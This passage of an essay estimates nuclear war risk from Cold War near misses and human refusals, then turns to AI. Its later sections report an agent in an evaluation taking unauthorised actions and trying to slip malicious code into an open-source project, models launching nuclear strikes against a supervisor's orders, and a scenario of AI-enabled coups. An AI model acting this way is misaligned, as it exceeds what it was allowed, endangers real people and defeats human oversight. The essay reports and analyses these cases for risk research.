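| 1 | 0.024 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 0.74 | 1.6% | 1.2% |

On these assumptions, then, near misses raise the estimated yearly risk of failure, but only modestly. The first one doubles the estimated challenge rate but reduces the estimated chance that a challenge ends in failure by only a third, from 1/2 to 1/3. By the eighth, the two effects nearly cancel. No number of near misses raises the analyst's estimate above 1 in 82, or about 1.2% a year, because a much higher rate would be hard to reconcile with 81 years without a failure.

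Whether near misses raise or lower her estimate depends on what she was unsure about. If she already knew that r was 0.9 and was unsure only about how often challenges happen, eight near misses would raise her estimate ninefold, from 0.12% to 1.1% a year. If she instead knew that there was one challenge every ten years and was unsure how well the safeguards worked, eight near misses would lower her estimate from 5% to 1% a year.

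This fits a hypothesis about everyday near misses. *Warning, or False Alarm* (Sandman, 2015) suggests that people who know a behaviour often causes accidents see a near miss as a warning, while people who don't know how dangerous it is see a near miss as a sign that the risk is low. Both reactions can be reasonable, because a safety officer who has studied hundreds of accidents already has a good idea of r, while a worker who has just had a near miss may be learning about r for the first time.

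If the analyst instead gives λ the probability density 4λe^(−2λ), which also has a mean of 1 but makes very low challenge rates less likely, the two effects cancel exactly. Her estimate is then 1 in 83, or 1.2% a year, whether the record contains no near misses or sixty. Anyone who says a list of close calls shows that the risk is high or low is therefore relying on an assumption about how common challenges were and how good the safeguards were before the list began.

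### If survival does not count as evidence

The dispute about the anthropic shadow comes down to one step in this calculation. Someone who takes survival for granted divides the probability of the record by the probability that no challenge led to a failure, which leaves

e^(−λrT) × (λrT)^n / n!

Here λ and r appear only as the product λr, the rate at which people see safeguards hold, so we can no longer use the record to distinguish frequent challenges met by weak safeguards from rare challenges met by strong ones.

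A world with λ = 0.2 and r = 0.5 and a world with λ = 0.1 and r = 1 should both produce about eight holds in 81 years. But the first should also produce about eight failures, and has only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of producing none. Counting survival as evidence therefore favours the second, safer world by about 3,300 to 1, while conditioning on survival favours neither. Thomas and others argue for counting it, and their reasons are better than those against.

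### Eight risks of one in four

In Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), a podcast conversation with Toby Ord, Julia Galef gives a 25% chance of disaster for many of the near misses. If eight independent incidents each carried that risk, the chance of escaping them all would be 0.75^8, or about 10%, so either the estimates are too high or we were lucky.

The better explanation depends on how firmly she holds the 25%. Suppose her confidence in it is about what she would have after seeing four similar incidents, one of which led to war. After eight more without a war, she has one war in twelve incidents, and her estimate falls to about 8%. If her confidence is instead equivalent to having seen forty incidents, ten of which led to war, the same eight lower her estimate only to 21%, and she has to attribute most of the record to luck. Nobody has close to forty comparable incidents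 to draw on, so the better conclusion is that 25% was too high for most of these cases, though it might still be right for one or two.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, also considers about 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that B-59's crew would have used the nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. He reasons similarly about Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999. An American four-star general gave an order that might have led to fighting between NATO and Russian troops, and a British three-star general refused, saying, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Since one of the two generals was willing to take the risk, Hellman's rough first estimate is a 50% chance that another officer in the British general's place would have complied.

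This is very weak evidence. Even if the two generals were a random sample of senior officers, a uniform prior would give a 90% interval of about 14% to 86% for the share who would refuse. They were not a random sample, because the incident is famous for their disagreement. Using one torpedo also would not necessarily have led to a full-scale war.

### Published estimates

Hellman made one of the first attempts to calculate the annual risk. In 2008 he considered a single route to a full-scale nuclear war, through a crisis like the one over Cuba, and multiplied four numbers:

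- events that could start such a crisis, at 0.06 a year;
- the chance that one of them grows into a crisis, at 1 in 3;
- the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, between 0.1 and 0.5;
- the chance that this use leads to full-scale war, also between 0.1 and 0.5.

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. (Hellman later recalled the lower limit for the third number as 0.01, but only 0.1 reproduces his result.) In a short summary, Hellman treated the range as a lower bound because it left out every other route to war. He compared the risk to that of living next to between 200 and 5,000 nuclear power stations, since he put the chance of a catastrophic failure at a modern station below 0.0001% a year.

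The first two numbers come from very little history. Baum and colleagues note that Hellman had only three initiating events: the Cuban crisis, a threat by Ronald Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for a NATO missile defence system in Eastern Europe. With slightly different luck, he might have had one or five. If one of the three events became a crisis, a uniform prior gives a 90% interval of about 10% to 75% for the chance that an initiating event becomes a crisis. The last two numbers are guesses, as Hellman acknowledged by using ranges.

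His later estimate, from 2021, is about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He argues that 10% is too high because the world had gone 66 years without nuclear war since 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals. He also argues that 0.1% is too low because it implies about a thousand years of safety. At a rate of one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

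The argument for the lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed widely. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. If Kennedy's lower figure also applied to nuclear war, 15 such crises would almost certainly lead to one. If Bundy was right, the chance would be only about 14%, and Hellman's reason for rejecting 0.1% would fail. Hellman replies that estimates from the time need revising, because the Americans didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes or the Soviet battlefield weapons in Cuba. That is a good reason to think Bundy's estimate was too low, but not enough to work out a better one.

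After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the earlier nuclear risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years and the wartime risk to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1.1% to 17% a year. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the three years after he wrote. The chance of that was 58% if the annual risk was 17% and about 97% if it had stayed at 1.1%, so the outcome favors the lower figure by a factor of less than two, which is too little to settle whether he was right.

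Baum and colleagues identified 14 ways a nuclear war could start and collected 60 historical incidents, which they believed might be the largest such collection. They declined to give a probability because that would have required judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about this. They cite Lewis and colleagues, who think many incidents came quite close, and Tertrais, who thinks none did.

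The statistician Spencer Graves objects to this kind of restraint. He lists incidents, models the time between them, and estimates the chance that a repetition of each would lead to war. When a critic called this speculation, Graves answered that people who refuse to speculate behave just as they would if the probability were negligible. He has a point about policy, since governments act on some view of the risk whether or not they write it down. But an invented number can give false confidence. James Scouras, who edited the collection in which Hellman's chapter appears, warns that published estimates differ widely and are "all of questionable validity".

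### Scoring the barriers that were left

Engineers learn more from near misses by examining how each one unfolded than by treating them all alike. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss, with heads for nuclear war and tails for peace. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge before it fell. How it fell is evidence about how the coin is weighted, and recording only the result loses that evidence.

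His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. The first two of these four steps had therefore happened repeatedly before the crash, and engineers could have used fires on other aircraft to estimate how likely the other two were.

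Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that estimates how close near misses at nuclear plants came to damaging the reactor core. Analysts take the failure of some safety barriers as given and calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too, damaging the core. They call an event an accident precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The lining held, but the commission's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

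Like q in the earlier calculation, this score is the probability that every later barrier would have failed. Analysts can roughly estimate the accident rate by adding up the scores over a period and dividing by the number of years. Eight nuclear incidents in 81 years would imply a rate of about 2.5% a year if each scored 0.25, or about 0.1% if each scored 0.01. The scores matter more than the length of the list, which is why Baum and colleagues stopped where they did.

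The value of a near miss as evidence also depends on what prevented the accident. American aviation authorities grade near collisions this way, according to notes to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' figures. In the worst grade, the aircraft missed each other by chance, usually by less than 100 feet. In the next, they would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. In the mildest, a collision was improbable whatever the pilots did. Only the middle grade is much evidence of good piloting. By the same standard, the crash near Thule is no evidence that safeguards work, because chance decided where the bomber came down. But the controller in Alaska who corrected the lost B-52's course does deserve credit.

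Precursor analysis works well for reactors because engineers have tested thousands of similar pumps and valves and know how often they fail. For nuclear war, such data exist only for the lowest barriers. Baum and colleagues summarise a model of false alarms that follows the American chain of conferences. It multiplies the rate of alarms by the chance of passing each level and by the chance that the President then decides to launch. In Hart and Goldwater's figures, 147 possible threats over 18 months led to four threat assessment conferences, so the chance of passing the first level was about 3%.

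None of those four conferences led to a missile attack conference with the President. With a uniform prior, four such cases give a 1 in 6 chance that the next will lead to one, which implies a missile attack conference roughly every two years. There has never been one, so the prior was much too pessimistic here. There are no cases of the President's own decision, so any estimate for that step depends entirely on the prior.

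### Challenges that arrive together

The assumption that challenges are independent is also wrong, and the error matters most in a crisis. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years he considered, which would make it about 80 times as dangerous as an average month. Baum and colleagues explain that risks cluster like this because tension makes wars and false alarms more frequent and leaders more likely to act on them.

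Suppose safeguards hold 99% of the time in calm periods but only 50% of the time in a crisis, and that one challenge in ten comes during a crisis. On average, they hold 94% of the time. They would hold through five challenges scattered at random about 74% of the time, but through five in the same crisis only about 3% of the time. An analyst who knew only the average would badly underestimate the danger of a crisis.

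According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), risk analysts normally deal with this by using conditional probabilities, estimating the chance of each step given the steps before it instead of multiplying averages. But analysts still have to know those probabilities, and Toton and Scouras argue that in a system this complex, parts that each work properly can interact in ways that cause the whole to fail. A list of failed components would not help analysts predict such a failure.

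A run of successes is also weaker evidence when the successes are not independent. If the same thing explains several holds, such as Kennedy's caution throughout October 1962, they are closer to one success than to several. The evidence is also weaker if we doubt that the cases were real challenges, because an untested safeguard would have "held" however bad it was. The table shows how strong the evidence from eight holds is under a uniform prior on r.

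| How the eight cases count | Chance that safeguards hold in the next real challenge |
|---|---|
| Eight real, independent challenges | 90% |
| Five came from one crisis and count as one | 83% |
| Each had only an even chance of being a real challenge | 80% |
| All eight had the same cause and count as one | 67% |

These figures are also valid only if a failure would have been on the list, and they would need a further correction for selective reporting. Counting the eight near misses as one changes the estimate of annual risk less, from 1.1% to 0.8% under the combined formula, because most of the information in that estimate comes from the 81 years without a war. The near misses mainly affect how the analyst explains those years, and whether she should worry more about the number of challenges or the safeguards against them.

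## Whether past refusals carry over to new safeguards

Even an accurate estimate of the probability that a safeguard will hold predicts the future only if the next challenge resembles the earlier ones. Russia has since replaced the satellites Petrov monitored, and NORAD's engineers removed the test message behind the alarms of June 1980. Even if we learned that Cold War officers had rejected nine false alarms in ten, we would still need to know how much of that success depended on equipment, procedures and habits that no longer exist.

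### What counts as proven in use

Engineers face the same problem when they want to put an old component into a new safety system, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) explains that if nobody has assessed the component under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, a plant can use it only if it is "proven in use" or, under a related standard, has a history of "prior use".

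A long history of use is not enough to show that a safeguard will work in a new setting. In *Prior use*, EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, asks for verifiable operating experience from very similar applications. Omron, which makes industrial controls, cites the clause of the IEC 61508 safety standard that requires the earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones, or sufficiently close. Engineers have to cover any difference with analysis and tests. The IEC, which publishes the standard, set out requirements for proven-in-use claims about existing software at only the lower two of its four safety levels (IEC, 2016). The second level allows a system that acts only on demand to fail between once in 100 demands and once in 1,000.

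The record of refusals falls far short of this standard. It has a handful of cases, which involved a satellite bunker, a submarine and an intelligence staff, and much of the testimony is disputed.

A better record would also support less than most people expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed that failures come at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no information about that rate. The probability that the system will run for a further time t without failing is then

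t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this is one half, so a system that has run without failure has an even chance of doing so again for the same length of time, much like the earlier rule for a run of holds. Aviation authorities wanted some aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. If engineers relied on testing alone, they would have to watch such a system run without failure for about 114,000 years to have even odds of another billion hours without failure.

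An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than the record. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. That person must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before the test starts.

After 81 years without a nuclear war, the same formula gives an 89% chance of another ten years without one and a 45% chance of another hundred. Even these figures depend on the system staying the same.

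More data from the old system can't show whether the system has stayed the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a new product may have some important feature that none of the earlier ones had, and they knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. For example, it is unclear whether experience with an automatic landing system should count when engineers build a system that controls the whole flight electronically, and if so, how much.

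Repairs raise the same difficulty because they can introduce new faults, and there is no limit to how much worse a new fault might be. Engineers can be confident in a repaired system only after running it for a long time without the change causing a failure. NORAD's first repair in June 1980 failed. Later repairs were better, but they also changed the system, so the record from before 1980 is of a somewhat different one.

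### What made refusal possible

Even if we can't apply the old hold probability to a new safeguard, we may be able to carry over the conditions that produced it. Four conditions seem to have helped the people who held back. They had time to think, information from a second source, some reason to distrust the alarm or order, and a situation in which doing nothing was fairly safe. The table compares three recorded refusals with two shootdowns.

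| Case | Time to decide | Independent information | Reason for doubt | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | About ten minutes | Ground radars showed nothing | A new system, and an attack with only five missiles | The alarm went up the chain, but no missile left |
| Arkhipov, 1962 (Ketov's version) | A few moments, because the stairs were blocked | He could see the Americans signalling | The signals did not fit an attack | The torpedo stayed in its tube |
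| Perroots, 1983 | No fixed deadline | Little | The Soviet activity looked like a reaction to the exercise | American forces stayed as they were |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Under four minutes | Correct data on the ship's own system | An officer's warning that it might be an airliner | The airliner flew on, but an attacker could have hit the ship |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Seconds | None, because the message to the coordination centre failed | None that investigators reported | The airliner flew on, but a cruise missile could have hit its target |

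The comparison is suggestive, but it uses a few cases whose outcomes were already known. The Vincennes case also shows that a second source helps only if somebody consults it and reports it correctly.

Experiments give the list some independent support. Nurses refused an overdose far more often when they knew the drug and could talk to one another, and a 30-second limit made people less likely to correct a chatbot's mistakes. Designers can provide knowledge, consultation and time, but it is harder to provide a reason for doubt. Petrov had one because his satellites were new and unreliable. A navy or air force shouldn't build worse sensors to keep its officers sceptical, but it could tell them how often the system errs, in what circumstances, and which other sensor to check.

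### When doing nothing is no longer safe

Few retellings mention the information in the last column of the table. A nuclear torpedo fires only if several people act. A crew that argues, freezes or waits for a clearer order therefore prevents the launch for the moment, just as a crew that refuses on principle does. Much of what people call refusal in the record may have been hesitation.

Now suppose engineers reverse the default, so that the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it within a set time. Suppose also that an officer facing a false alarm has a 40% chance of accepting it and acting on it, a 45% chance of still being undecided when time runs out, and a 15% chance of actively rejecting it.

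| Design | What prevents the mistaken action | Hold probability |
|---|---|---|
| The machine waits for the officer to approve | Rejection or indecision | 60% |
| The machine proceeds unless the officer objects | Rejection only | 15% |

The officer is the same in both designs. The percentages are invented, but the second can never exceed the first, and the gap between them is the chance of indecision. A refusal rate measured under the first design is therefore weak evidence about the second unless someone also recorded how many people refused outright and how many merely failed to act.

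Petrov's position fell between the two designs, because his silence would not have stopped the alarm but could not have launched a missile by itself. The largely automatic Patriot batteries of 2003 were closer to the second design.

Military planners have a reason to want an automatic default, because indecision during a real attack could leave a country unable to retaliate, and an enemy who expects that may be more tempted to strike. According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, Soviet planners in the 1980s considered a fully automatic system for retaliating after the leadership was dead, but instead built Perimeter, which left the last step to duty officers in a deep bunker. They evidently wanted some human judgement even in a system meant to guarantee retaliation. We don't know how the officers would have used that judgement.

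### People in nuclear launch decisions

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China had never jointly said so before. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea. The Lima statement is a political declaration with no way to check whether either side keeps to it.

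The record of refusals supports these commitments in one clear way, by showing that people can use knowledge that no designer thought to include, as Petrov did with what he had learned in briefings. People are also slow, which gives other evidence time to arrive.

Fear is a less certain advantage. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that AI models may lack part of what restrains people because they do not feel it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) warns that AI's speed and lack of emotion, often considered strengths, may be weaknesses in a crisis. But on B-59, fear and exhaustion seem to have led Savitsky to call for the torpedo.

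The bigger problem is that the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Petrov never had that decision, since his job was to assess a warning. A state could replace everyone in his position with software and still truthfully say that a person decides whether to launch. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review was broader, committing the United States to keep a person involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Jensen and colleagues expect that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders even if the models never make the decision.

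A president in that position would still have the authority to refuse, but she could lose most of the conditions that helped earlier refusers. If one AI system combines the satellite data, radar data and intelligence into a summary, she no longer has independent sources to compare, so she has less reason to refuse. If the system finishes in seconds, her advisers may expect her to answer just as fast.

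### Losing the people who could refuse

Some people refuse an order because they doubt its legitimacy rather than its factual basis. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build on this kind of case to argue that anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many other people to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their cooperation.

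This argument holds even if people rarely refuse. Suppose a plan needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 92%. If the plan instead uses 50 copies of an AI system that has a 5% chance of refusing, and all the copies react the same way, the chance of any refusal is still 5%. Real soldiers are not independent, and a commander can often replace one who refuses, so 92% is too high an estimate of the chance that a refusal stops the plan. But someone is still more likely to refuse in a group of people than among identical copies, so human reluctance can protect a country even when most individuals obey.

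The nuclear stories are only a loose guide here. Petrov's refusal helped because he was right about the facts, whereas the soldiers' refusal would help because the plotters could not carry out the plan without them. Davidson and colleagues propose, among other measures, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason not to expect too much from this. In experiments, versions of the same program written by separate teams still failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

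In July 2026 a human refusal directly stopped an AI system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber evaluation in which some agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases only narrowly avoided harm because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

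The code stayed out of the project unless the maintainer let it in, a safe default that Petrov partly lacked. The case is also less exposed to selective reporting than the Cold War stories, because AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation and would probably have found out if the maintainer had accepted the code. Still, this was one decision by one person, and a busier or less careful maintainer might have let the code in.

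### The case for trusting a machine's refusals

A defender of automation can use much of this to argue for machines. Nobody can repeat Petrov's night a thousand times or find out what his colleagues would have done, but engineers can test a machine on thousands of false alarms and count every failure. They can also run the same software on every shift, so that safety no longer depends on who is on duty.

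If a system rejects 3,000 independent false alarms without a mistake, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such alarms is below 1 in 1,000. The famous cases of human refusal could not support a claim like that even if every detail were true.

Better sensors might help even more. The expected number of failures a year is λ × (1 − r), so a state can reduce it by having fewer false alarms or by handling them better. Suppose there is one serious alarm every ten years and r is 0.95, which gives 0.005 failures a year. If new sensors cut the alarms to one a century, the risk falls as long as r stays above 0.5. People who want to keep a human judge for every alarm should therefore compare the whole system with its replacement, not just the officer with the computer.

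That comparison is difficult because λ and r are not independent. Better filters remove the easy false alarms first, so those that remain tend to be more convincing. Officers who see few errors also get less practice at catching them. And a system can lower its false alarm rate by ignoring more signals, including real ones. Littlewood and Strigini used a new alarm system as an example. Its effect on safety depends on its rates of false and missed alarms, how it presents information and how operators are trained. That effect is fairly easy to assess only if the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one.

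The 3,000 trials also have to resemble the real event. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after cheaper computing had made far more simulated testing possible. They accepted that this helped, and stressed that they had never set a fixed limit on what engineers could demonstrate. But they thought the main doubt was now whether the test itself could be trusted, including the part that decides which answers are correct. For nuclear warning, the people who write the false alarms can include only the kinds they have thought of, and few people before 1983 would have thought of sunlight on cloud tops.

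The machine's consistency is useful only if the response it gives each time is a good one. If the software has a blind spot, every shift that uses it has the same one. And when developers update the software, much of the old test record is evidence about the previous version.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to measure how AI systems behave in such situations. The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, had language models act as the leaders of invented countries. Some models launched nuclear strikes, and GPT-3.5 once justified a full nuclear attack as a way to remove a rival's nuclear threat. Three studies from 2026 used newer models and reached very different figures.

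Payne had three models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from minor ones to surrender.

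Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a time limit, but used them in every game that had one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. Random accidents also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. In the main text, Payne attributes the all-out nuclear war that ended two of GPT-5.2's games to these accidents, but some footnotes list it as the model's own choice.

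Jensen and colleagues used a more static test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which the model had to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its crisis answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers for 24%. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often.

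The third study, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), varied the language. It asked nine models to make the last move in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt told them to win and did not mention civilians or morality. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In another test with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%. Each condition had only 30 runs, so zero launches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

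GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A long crisis with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | The last move against a defenceless opponent | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

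The rows measure slightly different things, since a game contains many decisions and the model settings also differed. But no plausible adjustment would turn them into a single hold probability. The similarity condition therefore applies fully to these models. The 380,000 answers provide substantial evidence of how the models respond to one kind of question, but very little evidence of what they would do in a different setting. The record also becomes outdated quickly. The three studies tested three different versions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6.

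The results also don't show that models are more dangerous than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They cite an earlier wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that wargame had no nuclear options. Most early participants in Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality exercise also chose to retaliate. Payne adds that survivorship bias may make human restraint look stronger than it is.

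None of the three studies tested the kind of refusal Petrov is famous for. Jensen and colleagues use "refusal" to mean that a model declined to answer the question at all. Payne and Touchent asked models to choose a strategy, not to judge whether an alarm was false. A machine's disobedience isn't necessarily protective either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and states that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will escalate catastrophically in military use.

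A more relevant test would give a model both real and false warnings, let it consult other sensors that sometimes fail, and vary the time limit and the default. Researchers would count how often it rejected false warnings and how often it dismissed real ones. They could also test officers in the same trials to get the human comparison that the Cold War record can't provide.
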